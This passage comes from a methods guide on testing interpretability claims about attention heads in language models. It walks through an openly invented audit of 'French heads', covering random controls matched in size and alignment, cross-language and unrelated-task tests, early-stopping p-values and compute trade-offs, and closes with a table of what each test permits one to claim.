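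The researcher then compares each of the 12 heads with 239 random changes of the same length, made at the same point in the model. With a Holm correction for 12 heads, 239 is the smallest number of random changes that allows a corrected p-value of .05, since 12/240 = .05. Three heads fail because at least 20 of the random changes have as large an effect. Head C, with 30, has an uncorrected p-value of 31/240, or .13. The other nine pass, so the researcher can say that their effects are larger than those of random changes of equal size.

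When the researcher also matches the controls on alignment with the readout direction, only three of the nine heads still have clearly larger effects than the controls. Under the plan, the researcher keeps the other six, because a head that writes French has to push in that direction, but must report that size and alignment are enough to explain their effects.

Matched controls can weaken real claims too. Brinton and colleagues found that ablating ten translation heads weakened the preference for grammatical sentences in all eight languages tested, but ablating random heads from the same layers had effects of about the same size. They argue that the consistent direction across languages suggests the translation heads serve both tasks. The argument would be stronger if they had shown that few random sets of heads weaken the preference in all eight languages.

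In the invented audit, the Spanish test removes no heads, but it shows that "French heads" is the wrong name for the group, because seven of the nine affect Spanish at least half as much as French. The addition test then removes two of those seven, including head D, because they affect addition at least half as much as French. The researcher chose sums that the model usually gets right. In Huang's experiment, GPT-2 Small answered none of the additions correctly, so that test couldn't show whether the copying heads support a task that the model can do.

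Seven heads remain, and the researcher tests them together on the last 200 pairs. Replacing their outputs with the all-language means lowers the preference for French from +5.0 to +1.8. The same intervention lowers the addition measure by 0.2, so the drop for French is 3.0 points larger. Among 999 random sets of heads from the same layers, each rescaled to make an equally large combined change, the largest drop for French is 0.9 and the largest difference between the tasks is 0.7, so both p-values are .001. On these new prompts, one of the two heads that seemed to matter only for French also affects Spanish, so its apparent specificity was partly due to chance.

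The heads still don't account for French output by themselves. The average preference for French stays positive without them, and copying their French outputs into English runs raises the measure only from −7.0 to −3.4. The audit replaces the proposal that 20 heads carry French output with a narrower claim. On antonym prompts in this model, seven heads contribute to French output, and six of them also contribute to Spanish.

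Calling these seven heads *the* French circuit would require more evidence. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) proposes three strict tests. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other, the performance of the model without the circuit should be unrelated to the full model's, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. The seven heads would probably fail the second test, because the model still prefers French without them.

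### When there is only enough computing power for half the tests

The tests need very different numbers of model runs. The invented audit takes about 1.41 million runs after the heads have been chosen. The controls for individual heads account for 1.0 million of these, while the Spanish and addition tests on individual heads take only 3,600. An experimenter who can do only half the runs should therefore keep the Spanish and addition tests, drop the controls for individual heads, and compare the whole set of heads with random sets. This takes less than a third of the runs, but the conclusion then applies to the set and not to any particular head.

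Huang's way of building controls can reduce the number of runs further. He recorded the effect of ablating each head, then averaged these values to form 1,000 control sets without running the model again. If the seven invented heads were in five layers, recording the effects of all 160 heads in those layers on 200 prompts would take 32,000 runs. But averages of separate effects can't show how heads interact, so the experimenter should still ablate all the heads in the real set together, and do the same for a few control sets.

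The experimenter can also stop drawing controls early. Fischer, Barry and Ramdas (2024), in *Multiple testing with anytime-valid Monte-Carlo p-values*, describe a rule that fixes a number of losses, h, in advance. A loss is a control that matches or beats the candidates. After t draws with L losses, and until L reaches h, the p-value is

p = h / (t + h − L)

With h = 10, the experimenter can claim a result at the .05 level after 190 draws without a loss, or give up after ten losses. A standard test with 999 planned draws needs at least 950 before a pass is certain. With h = 1, 19 draws without a loss are enough, but a single loss ends the test. Checking an ordinary p-value after every draw and stopping once it falls below .05 would not be valid.

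It is better to drop a test, along with the claim that depends on it, than to run every test on too few prompts. An experimenter who can't test Spanish can still report that the heads affect French output, but shouldn't call them French heads. The instrument checks and the separate prompts for the final result should stay, because all the other results depend on them.

### What each test permits

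Each sentence in the last column assumes that the relevant earlier tests passed, and applies only to the model and kind of prompt tested.

| Test | Rival explanation | What failing means | Strongest sentence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive control and code checks | The intervention or measure doesn't work | No other result is interpretable yet | "The method can detect a language signal in this model." |
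| Direct patching on new prompts | The gradient estimate was wrong, or the head scored high by luck | Drop the head from the list | "Swapping this head's French output for its English output weakens the preference for French." |
| Mean over all languages | The patch worked by inserting English | The head may push towards English instead | "The preference for French depends partly on what this head writes on French prompts." |
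| Controls of equal size | Any change this large would have the effect | Size may explain the result | "This head has a larger effect than random changes of equal size." |
| Controls of equal size and alignment | The change simply points along the readout direction | The head may still write French, but nothing more is needed to explain its effect | "Later components respond to this head more than its size and alignment predict." |
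| Other languages | The head serves several languages | Name the languages it affects | "This head matters more for French than for the other languages tested." |
| Unrelated task | Removing the head damages the model generally | Don't call it a language head | "This head matters more for output language than for the unrelated task." |
| Whole set on a third group of prompts | Repeated selection exaggerated the effects, or the heads don't work together | The separate results don't support a claim about the set | "Together, these heads contribute to French output." |
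| Only the set left intact | Other components do part of the work | Say "contribute to", not "produce" | "These heads are sufficient for French output when the rest of the model has its replacement values." |
| Separate cues and earlier layers | The heads pass on an earlier choice | Say "carry", not "choose" | "These heads help turn the cues in the prompt into a choice of French." |
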